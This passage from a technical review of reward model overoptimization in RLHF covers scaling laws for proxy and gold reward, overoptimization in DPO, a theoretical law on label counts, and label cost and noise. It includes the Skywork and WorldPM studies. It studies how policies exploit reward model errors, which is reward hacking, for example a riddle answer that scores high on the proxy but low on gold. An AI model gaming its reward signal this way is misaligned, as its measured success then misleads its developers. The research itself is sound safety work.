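| Training | Validation loss | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
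| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Three extra passes over the same data produced only about 7% of the improvement that 6,000 new comparisons did, and didn't change gold reward. The small model lacked information, which repetition can't supply. This is good evidence that finite-sample error caused much of the problem at this scale, consistent with the optimistic argument.

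However, the data sweep didn't produce a clean formula, because the two coefficients changed less regularly with the number of labels than with the size of the reward model. The first law for dataset size came from Aouad and colleagues in 2026.

### Validation loss as a common currency

Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with the same validation loss might withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more labels. If so, developers could use validation loss to work out how much extra data would match a given increase in model size. The researchers plotted validation loss against gold reward at n = 1,000 and described the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

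Later work makes the hypothesis look doubtful outside that setting. Validation loss measures performance on the starting policy's responses, so, like held-out error, it can miss errors on the responses the policy produces later in training. Reinforcement learning also depends on how widely the scores are spread, as well as on how responses are ranked. A reward model can rank responses perfectly but give them nearly identical scores, which leaves the policy little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), more accurate reward models weren't always better at training a policy, and a measure combining accuracy with the spread of the scores predicted gains in true reward better than either one alone. Accuracy still helped, since a policy trained with a perfectly accurate reward model reached a given true reward with much less KL divergence.

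Raychev and colleagues found that, at every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on the fixed validation set than judges that answered immediately. Yet the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two groups were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. But even within a single training run, a 4B reasoning judge saved partway through, at 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version at 82.3%.

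Trained judges reached higher peaks than untrained ones, so accuracy has some use. But a judge can gain a few points of accuracy on familiar responses while getting worse on the responses that the optimized policy will write.

### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy didn't exploit a reward model's mistakes faster than a smaller one. They compared policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Results with a 3B reward model were similar. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites this finding to justify its choice of policy.

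That finding rests on only two sizes, and Raychev and colleagues saw a different pattern with reasoning judges. Their 8B policy reached the highest peak, but it did so after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the 4B policy and nearly the full 460 for smaller ones. Under a judge that answered immediately, the 8B policy kept improving until step 450. The results aren't directly comparable because one study located the peak by KL divergence and the other by training steps. Still, the 2026 curves are a reason not to assume that a reward model safe for one policy will be safe for a larger one.

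In the 2022 runs, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the strength of the widely used KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner, so it worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

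### What the two coefficients stand for

Two of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law help interpret the formulas. Proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to $d$, while gold reward began with a shallower slope. Gao and colleagues attribute this shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart. If proxy reward rose by 1.5 for each unit of $d$ and $\alpha$ were 1, a third of the initial proxy gain would be noise. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in these experiments.

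"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. If that is right, $\beta$ falls with size because larger reward models extrapolate better, and using a larger reward model in reinforcement learning mainly reduced failures at the extremes.

The case for the extremal explanation rests partly on ruling out Gaussian noise, which can't explain the decline alone. Heavy-tailed noise and errors that depend on true quality remain possible explanations. Varying only the kinds of response in the training data would have tested the extremal explanation directly, but the experiment didn't include this test.

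### When the gold model is wrong

One prompt in the 2022 paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy was used to pick the best of 10 draws, the result was "A sponge", the right answer, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 draws was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. This rise in proxy score and fall in gold score fits the experiment's definition of overoptimization.

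At n = 30,000, the winning answer described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's. It is therefore the better answer by the experiment's definition, and a proxy that learned to prefer it would count as more accurate.

Scaling cannot reveal such an error in this design, because the gold model both labels the training data and scores the results. The curves measure only how closely a proxy matches the gold model. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. Their proxies and gold model all started from GPT-3 models, so they may share mistakes that a person wouldn't make, and the curves would then understate the gap between a proxy and real people.

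The 2026 sweep has the same weakness, and its researchers looked for signs of it. In one of the runs with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. A different, larger model compared stories produced under the two kinds of judge and chose those from the immediate-answer kind in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The advantage measured by the gold model may therefore partly reflect that model's own biases. A rise in gold reward with scale is clear evidence of better imitation, but it is much weaker evidence that the writing improved.

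### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference labels. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes the ideal solution to the penalized objective and solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so we can write the Bradley-Terry loss entirely in terms of the policy's probabilities. Minimizing the loss trains the policy, which also serves as an implicit reward model.

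In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization even in methods with no separate score to exploit. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person. As KL divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell under all three methods.

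The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data support modelling the rise and fall in terms of $d$, but they don't favour either formula.

Larger models did better here too. The 1B model drifted much further from its starting point under the same penalties and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model overoptimized less, and with IPO it did so little or not at all. In these methods, the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so the improvement could come from a larger reward model, a larger policy, or both.

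Smaller models also relied more on length. Response length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward for the 1B model than for the larger ones, which is consistent with capacity error, where a model too small to represent quality relies on a simpler feature instead. Correcting for length didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was only one of the features the models exploited.

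With weak penalties, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and then got worse. In direct methods, training on more labels also means more optimization, so the benefit of more data comes with the harm of more optimization pressure. The decline therefore doesn't show that the remaining labels were harmful. The usual training statistics could not have identified the best stopping point, because among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no visible relationship with the win rate.

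Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little a preference dataset constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the only two labels compare the first two, with one win each. The loss depends only on how the policy has changed the odds between those two. If the starting policy gave them equal probability, any policy that keeps them equal has the lowest possible loss. That includes a policy that gives each of them 50%, but also one that gives each of them 1% and the third response 98%, although no label involves the third response. In a small simulation with a single preference label, all three methods shifted probability onto responses outside the data.

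This is the simplest kind of coverage gap. A thousand more comparisons of the first two responses would give a very precise estimate of their relative quality but no more information about the third response's value. A few comparisons that included the third would begin to constrain it.

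## How much each further label buys

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied the formula for dataset size that the 2022 experiments had lacked. Suppose developers have $M$ preference labels and let the policy move up to $K$ nats from its starting point. The largest gain in gold reward they can expect then grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ limits the real improvement. More labels therefore don't help while $K$ is well below $\log M$, and once $K$ is well above it, further optimization brings no real improvement even if the proxy reward keeps rising.

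### Choosing one response from many

The derivation treats RLHF as a selection problem. It assumes a long list of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the responses are suitable answers. The developers choose $M$ pairs of responses without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and labellers compare the responses in each pair. The starting policy picks a suitable response with no information about rewards, so its average gold reward is $\mu$. The optimized policy has access to the labels when it picks, and its gain is its average gold reward minus $\mu$.

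The fraction $p$ measures how widely a label is useful. If $p$ is 1, every labelled response could answer every prompt. If $p$ is 0.01, about one labelled response in a hundred helps with a given prompt.

In this simplified model, labels follow the gold reward, with or without random noise, so there is no label error. Rewards are also independent across responses, so labelling one response gives no information about similar unlabelled ones. Real reward models generalize between similar responses, so only an experiment can show whether the formula holds for them.

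### Two limits on the gain

Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two independent halves. The half about optimization pressure goes as follows:

1. The starting policy's choice is unrelated to reward, so the reward $R$ of its response is normally distributed around $\mu$. For any positive number $t$, the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is therefore $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$.
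2. A standard inequality connects the two policies. For any quantity $f$, its average under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of $e^f$ under the starting policy.
3. Setting $f = t(R-\mu)$ and dividing by $t$ shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$.
4. This holds for every $t$, and the limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

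A gain of $x$ standard deviations therefore requires at least $x^2/2$ nats, which is half a nat for one standard deviation, 2 nats for two and 8 nats for four. The number of nats rises with the gain because very good responses are exponentially rare under the starting policy.

The half about labels starts by counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than to pick the best suitable response among the labelled ones, of which there are about $2pM$. Suppose, generously, that the labels revealed the exact reward of each. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, which gives the second limit. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of gaining nothing.)

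With $p = 1$, a gain of four standard deviations requires at least 1,500 labels, a gain of five requires 134,000, and a gain of six requires 33 million.

A policy can get reasonably close to these limits. With $M$ labels, labellers can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which ranks them completely. For 300,000 labels, that is 774 responses, and the best is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, against an upper limit of 5.2. For very large $M$ and $K$, the upper limit is at most about $\sqrt2$ times what this method achieves. A knockout tournament would find the best response with far fewer comparisons, but its later pairs depend on earlier results, which the model doesn't allow.

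Random noise in the labels does not change the form of the law. In the example, each of the 774 responses takes part in 773 comparisons, so its share of wins is a fairly reliable guide to its reward even if many individual results are wrong. Noise reduces the gain for small datasets, but this reduction shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

### The growth of $\sqrt{\log M}$

Increasing the number of labels 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ would require raising $M$ to the fourth power, from 600 labels to 130 billion.

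| Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Increase from doubling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 3.7% |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 3.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 2.5% |

For labels to keep up with optimization, $\log M$ has to grow as fast as $K$, so the number of labels has to grow like $e^K$. At 10 nats, $e^K$ is about 22,000. That is not the required number of labels, because the theory gives the growth rate but leaves the constant open. The upper bound requires at least 11,000 labels at 10 nats, and comparing every pair among 22,000 responses would take about 240 million labels.

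In best-of-n, reaching $K$ nats takes about $e^{K+1}$ draws, so the law implies that the number of draws a dataset can support grows in proportion to the number of labels. A developer who wants to benefit fully from ten times as many draws needs about ten times as many labels.

### Testing the law on language models

The experiment followed the 2022 design with larger models. A 70B reward model served as the gold model and labelled pairs of responses from a 4B chat model. Proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. For some of the 0.6B and 1.7B proxies, random noise had flipped 33.6% of the labels. The researchers optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward at any pressure they tried. They used best-of-n, up to 8 nats of pressure, and the ideal KL-penalized policy, which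 they approximated by reweighting the sampled responses by an exponential of the proxy reward.

The peak of each curve isolates the effect of $M$. The researchers fitted four formulas, each with its own intercept and slope, to the peaks. The table gives the share of variation that each formula explained ($R^2$) for the reweighted policy. Best-of-n gave very similar results.

| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
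|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 4B, clean | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |

These results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. With clean labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies but couldn't separate the formulas for the smallest one. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the 0.6B proxy. The choice matters for long extrapolations. Going from 300,000 labels to 90 billion, for example, would double $\log M$ but raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 41%.

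The paper's abstract reports fits of 97% to 99%, but only for clean labels. With noisy labels, the fits ranged from 94.7% to 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues suggest that it takes more labels to average out the noise before the predicted pattern becomes clear.

The formula still held when the data departed from the theory in some ways. For example, in all four prompts that the researchers examined, gold rewards had a longer tail of bad responses than a normal distribution would. But each fit rests on only ten models, and the 40% figure applies to $\sqrt{\log M}$, not to gold reward, because each fitted line has its own intercept. The researchers also enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The curve therefore shows how much labels on new prompts help, and further labels on the same prompts might help less. The labels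 did not come from humans, and the researchers selected from existing responses without training a policy.

### An ideal proxy that levels off

In the theory, gold reward never has to fall. The proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected gold reward, given all the labels. Averaged over datasets, any policy's proxy reward then equals its gold reward, so a policy can't raise one while lowering the other. Allowing more KL divergence only gives the policy more options. Gold reward rises until the policy has used all the information in the labels, then levels off.

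The ideal proxy discounts high scores that rest on weak evidence. Suppose gold rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two responses have noisy scores of 4 and 1. If the noise has a variance of 9 for the first and 0.25 for the second, their expected gold rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. The ideal proxy therefore chooses the second response, even though an ordinary proxy would choose the first. The pessimistic methods described earlier go further and deliberately underestimate poorly supported scores.

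This supports the overfitting view in one respect and weakens it in another. When labels are scarce but follow the gold reward, the decline comes from how the reward model uses them, so a better fitting method could remove it without new labels. But scarce labels also limit how much a policy can gain. No fitting method can remove that limit, and more data raises it very slowly. More labels can therefore delay or soften the decline long before they make heavy optimization worthwhile.

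The ideal proxy is also unattainable in practice, because computing it requires knowing the prior distribution of gold rewards and how labels depend on those rewards. If labellers share a bias that the calculation leaves out, the proxy becomes an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity, and gold reward can fall again.

### Gains from human labels

With human labellers there is no gold reward to plot, so researchers usually measure accuracy, the share of held-out labels that a reward model predicts correctly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. A fixed gain per doubling of the data means that accuracy grows linearly with $\log M$. At that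 rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added about 3.3%, and another 3.3% would take 448,000 more.

The usual counterexample is Meta's chat model, described in *Llama 2* (2023). The accuracy of its reward models was still rising when data collection ended. That trend covers only Meta's own labels, which made up about 1.4 million of the 2.9 million comparisons available to the reward models. More than a million of the others came from the website StackExchange. Meta's labels arrived in weekly batches, and later batches contained responses from newer versions of the policy, so the data was changing as well as growing.

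Even after all this, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted only 63.2% of the labels in the company's own helpfulness test. It was right on 80.7% of pairs where labellers had called one response significantly better, and on 54.7% where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Much of the error was on pairs that people also found hard to rank.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared four public preference datasets in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Doubling the number of examples helped most on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where it raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%. Doubling the other three raised accuracy less, and on all four datasets the 7B models improved less than the smaller ones.

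On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data usually made little difference and sometimes lowered the score. The choice of dataset mattered more. SafeRLHF was best for safety, HH-RLHF for reasoning and UltraFeedback for chat, at every dataset size. A reward model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF could outscore one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The formula of Aouad and colleagues does not account for this difference, because every label in their model is equally relevant.

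Very small models stop improving sooner. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters correctly predicted 60.4% of human labels after training on 10% of the dataset, 65.6% after 40%, and 64.9% after 50%. Capacity error could explain this plateau, so it is weak evidence about how much a larger model would gain from the same labels.

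### Disagreement between labellers

Accuracy can also level off because labellers disagree. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five ratings for each pair. The average rater agreed with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. *TASTE* therefore treats model accuracy above 78% as a likely sign that test data leaked into training or that the ground-truth labels are faulty.

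The rate at which labellers agree gives a range for the best accuracy a reward model can reach. Let $P$ be the probability that a random labeller prefers the first of two responses, and let $s = |2P-1|$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Two random labellers agree with probability $(1+s^2)/2$. A perfect reward model always picks the response most labellers prefer, so it matches a single label with probability $(1+s)/2$.

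In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which makes the average of $s^2$ equal to 0.44. The average of $s$ must then lie between 0.44 and 0.66, so a perfect reward model would score between 72% and 83%. It would score 72% if labellers were unanimous on 44% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether a reward model that has levelled off at 72% is perfect or could still gain up to 11 points.

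A reward model that matches a single labeller may therefore still have room to improve. On news summaries, the 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. By the same calculation, a perfect model would have agreed with labellers between 67% and 79% of the time.

Some researchers correct for disagreement instead. In *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, people chose among three options for each judgement and agreed with each other 71.7% of the time. If each person makes independent random mistakes about a true answer, this implies that a typical person is right 84% of the time. A model that matched 60.3% of the human judgements would match the truth about 69% of the time. But the correction defines the truth as whatever people would choose without random mistakes, so it can't detect a mistake that most of them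 share.

### Why random mistakes average out

Suppose random mistakes flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels. If labellers would otherwise prefer the first response with probability $P$, the data now favours it with probability

$$P' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $P'$ is above one half exactly when $P$ is. So with enough labels, the reward model still ranks the two responses correctly, but the difference between their scores is smaller. If $P$ is 0.9 and random mistakes flip 30% of the labels, $P'$ is 0.66, and the difference shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66.

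Noise does increase the number of labels needed. Flipping 30% of them shrinks the difference between $P'$ and one half to 40% of its original size, so ranking a pair with the same reliability takes roughly $1/0.4^2$, or about six, times as many labels.

Shen and colleagues flipped labels in their four datasets and found that accuracy held up fairly well until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. At 30%, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. The lower figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that began at 70% accuracy would keep 71% of it by guessing, which is right half the time. The predicted probabilities also moved towards one half as the noise increased, as the formula implies.

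Asking several people about the same pair also reduces noise. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with the researchers' own judgements rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Discarding labels that seemed unreliable generally made the reward model worse. A doubtful label on a new pair still contains some information, and the reward model can average out the noise across similar pairs.

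Averaging works only when mistakes are independent, so it does nothing about label error.

### Twelve million pairs without a gain

The company Skywork AI ran the largest public test of dataset size. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them with human labellers, language models and earlier reward models. They trained eight reward models of 0.6B to 8B parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks.

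One comparison of checked and unchecked data used an earlier version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model, which was trained on a small, carefully chosen set. With checked pairs, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. Training on about 290,000 examples, or 1.8% of that version, was enough for an 8B reward model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70B parameters.

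The flat result more likely came from many pairs being irrelevant, repetitive or wrong in a consistent direction than from independent random mistakes, which should have averaged out over 12 million pairs. A further experiment is evidence of consistent errors. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs that their checks had rejected and added them to the training data, the 8B model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so for many of those pairs the labels must have been wrong more often than right. They also cite WorldPM, another large study from 2025, in which more data helped with objective preferences but not subjective ones.

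The care taken over each human label mattered too. Starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0, Liu and colleagues used human labellers to check further data in three different ways:

| What the labellers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

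The same people did the labelling throughout, and the three sets of pairs were similar but not identical. Reward models trained on the unchecked sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. All these scores come from benchmarks with fixed responses, so they don't measure how far a policy could safely optimize against the reward model.

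### What labels cost

Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI system costs less than one cent. A small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers often discard much of the early data because its quality is poor. At $1 to $10 a label, the contract buys between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. Going from the low end of that range to the high end increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 10%.

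Because labels are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to get more out of a small dataset. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) began with 1,000 labelled pairs and created new ones by slightly altering the numbers a language model uses to represent each response. This can make a reward model behave more smoothly around the responses it has seen, but it adds no new human judgements.

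*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI labels at equal budgets, pricing a human label at $1.30 and a synthetic example at one to two cents. The team trained three models of 7B to 8B parameters with DPO, and an AI judge compared their outputs with reference answers. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models, and it never caught up on summarization.

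Small human datasets could even do harm. One of the three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, could already summarize fairly well before training:

| Human labels | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The first $7,800 of labels only returned the model to its starting score. The next $5,200 added 10 points, and the $2,600 after that added one. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little fine-tuning damaged an existing skill before there was enough data to improve it. The gains don't follow a smooth logarithmic curve, and in DPO more labels also mean more training, so the table isn't a direct test of the law proposed by Aouad and colleagues.

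Together, that law and these prices roughly show how the cost of labels grows with optimization pressure. The table assumes exactly $e^K$ labels, so the growth from row to row is more informative than any single figure.

| Optimization pressure | Labels | At $1.30 each | At one cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 150 | $190 | $1.50 |
| 10 nats | 22,000 | $29,000 | $220 |
| 15 nats | 3.3 million | $4.2 million | $33,000 |
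| 20 nats | 490 million | $630 million | $4.9 million |

The AI system's labels cost one cent each, 130 times less than human labels, so the same budget buys 130 times as many. Since the natural log of 130 is 4.9, the AI system's labels become affordable at about 5 nats more than human labels do. This assumes that both kinds of label follow the same gold reward.

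## Which errors shrink with scale and which stay

People on question-and-answer sites vote on each other's answers, which gives developers free preference labels, and far more of them than a labelling contract could. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used such votes in *WorldPM* to see which of a reward model's errors go away with scale.

Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University paired answers to the same question on StackExchange and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained reward models of 1.5B to 72B parameters on a single pass through the data, then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on test sets from other sources.

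In smaller trials with 800,000 pairs per site, a reward model trained on StackExchange votes scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Pairs separated by one or two votes trained reward models about as well as pairs separated by more than ten.

### Three kinds of test

The test sets fall into three groups. In the first, someone has planted a flaw in one of the answers, such as a factual error or a fluent reply to a different question. The second group has objectively correct answers, in areas such as coding, mathematics and graduate-level science. The third records the subjective preferences of trained experts, GPT-4 and users of the website Chatbot Arena. The table shows how the loss changed as training data grew.

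| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (3 sets) | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Objective answers (6 sets) | No improvement | Falls slightly on two sets, rises on harder ones | Falls on all |
| Subjective preferences (3 sets) | No fall | No fall | No fall |

On planted flaws, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. This looks like finite-sample error shrinking. The errors on the objective tests look more like capacity error, because millions of extra pairs did not improve the 1.5B model but kept improving the 72B one.

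Wang and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses policies exploit may come from too little training data. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, especially because people, not a gold model, supplied the labels. But the tests covered flaws chosen in advance, whereas policy optimization searches for whatever flaws remain. Suppose one in every 100 responses the policy writes is bad but gets the reward model's top score. Best-of-100 sampling then has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such response. If more data makes these responses ten times rarer, best-of-1,000 has the same chance, so the improvement offsets only about 2.3 nats of extra optimization.

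### Reliance on length and formatting

To explain the subjective results, the researchers measured how far the reward models relied on style. They did this in four steps:

1. For each held-out StackExchange pair, they recorded which answer was longer, which one voters preferred and which one the reward model scored higher.
2. They calculated the correlation between the voters' choice and length, using the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables.
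3. They calculated the same correlation for the reward model's choice.
4. They compared the two across model sizes and amounts of data, then repeated the exercise with formatting marks in place of length.

Voters' choices correlated positively with both length and formatting, and length mattered more. The reward models' choices correlated with style even more strongly than the voters' did, but this difference tended to shrink with more data and larger models.

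The accuracy figures show where the excess came from. Very early in training, a reward model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter answer had won. Accuracy then stayed roughly level on the first group and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data on the second. The model first learned an easy rule that suited most pairs, then improved on the exceptions.

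Suppose voters preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs. If each answer is equally likely to be listed first, phi is twice the share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen, minus 1. The voters' phi is therefore 0.20.

| Accuracy when longer answer won | Accuracy when shorter answer won | Reward model picks longer answer | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 57% | 66% | 0.33 |
| 82% | 73% | 60% | 0.20 |
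| 100% | 100% | 60% | 0.20 |

The first row uses the measured accuracies. In the second row the excess is gone, because mistakes favouring long answers and mistakes favouring short ones cancel out. The perfect fit in the third row doesn't lower phi further, because the remaining correlation is in the votes themselves.

Whether that remainder is an error depends on why people voted as they did. Longer answers often reflect more effort and contain more information, and if voters were responding to that, the correlation is partly justified. If voters simply like length, the remainder is label error, and another 15 million votes would reproduce it.

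### Why the subjective curves stayed flat

Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward models' preferences conflicted with those in the subjective tests. As the models came to rely less on length, they would score lower on any test whose labellers liked long answers.

They checked this by predicting each test label from both the difference in the reward model's scores and the difference in style between the answers. The prediction can then use style wherever the labellers did, so a reward model is no longer penalised for ignoring it. This changed the results considerably for the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the 72B model now generally beat the 7B one, although it remained slightly behind on the GPT-4 labels. But the loss still didn't fall with more training data. The adjustment made little difference to the expert labels, where the loss curve had also been flat, so a preference for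 length and formatting can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the test labels are wrong, and on those labels a better reward model has a higher loss. One Chatbot Arena user asked for a proof or disproof of the claim that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The claim is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9 but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user preferred a bogus proof to an answer with this counterexample. The reward model scored the bogus proof at −1.84 and the correct answer at 0.76, which gives a loss of 2.67 on that label. Guessing would have given a loss of only 0.69.

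Objective tests can also be biased. In one coding test that sampled answers from four models, Claude 3 Haiku's correct answers were mostly the shorter ones, with a correlation of about −0.6. The researchers removed Haiku's answers from the test.

The choice of judge also changed the apparent effect of scale. When the 72B reward model picked the best of 256 responses, its results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs on Arena Hard but peaked at 600,000 on AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks use an AI judge. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, while AlpacaEval's only has to pick the best output from a human perspective, and without a correction its scores closely followed length.

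Noise in the votes is a less likely cause. When the researchers discarded pairs where an existing 72B reward model disagreed with the vote, the RewardBench score rose from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for StackExchange. A model trained only on discarded StackExchange pairs got about 80% of RewardBench wrong. That doesn't prove those votes were mistakes, because pairs selected for disagreeing with a good reward model will teach the opposite of its preferences, whatever the reason for each vote.

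If the tests are flawed, the reward models may be improving in ways the curves don't show. If tastes differ, more StackExchange votes only give a better estimate of what StackExchange voters like. If a developer's users want something else, the difference between their preferences and the voters' is label error.

Training on the votes first still helped when the team fine-tuned 7B reward models on about 7,000 expert-labelled pairs. It raised accuracy on one set of planted flaws from 78.9% to 86.6%, but raised agreement with Chatbot Arena users only from 63.3% to 64.9%. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective preferences depends more on better ways of collecting and modelling preferences than on scaling up this kind of training.

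### Larger reward models in policy training

A lower loss is useful only if it leads to a better policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained reward models of 9B and 32B parameters on the same data and used each to train a 9B policy. The table gives each policy's scores in mathematics (MATH), science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and an average that also includes two other tests.

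| Reward model | Responses per prompt in training | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

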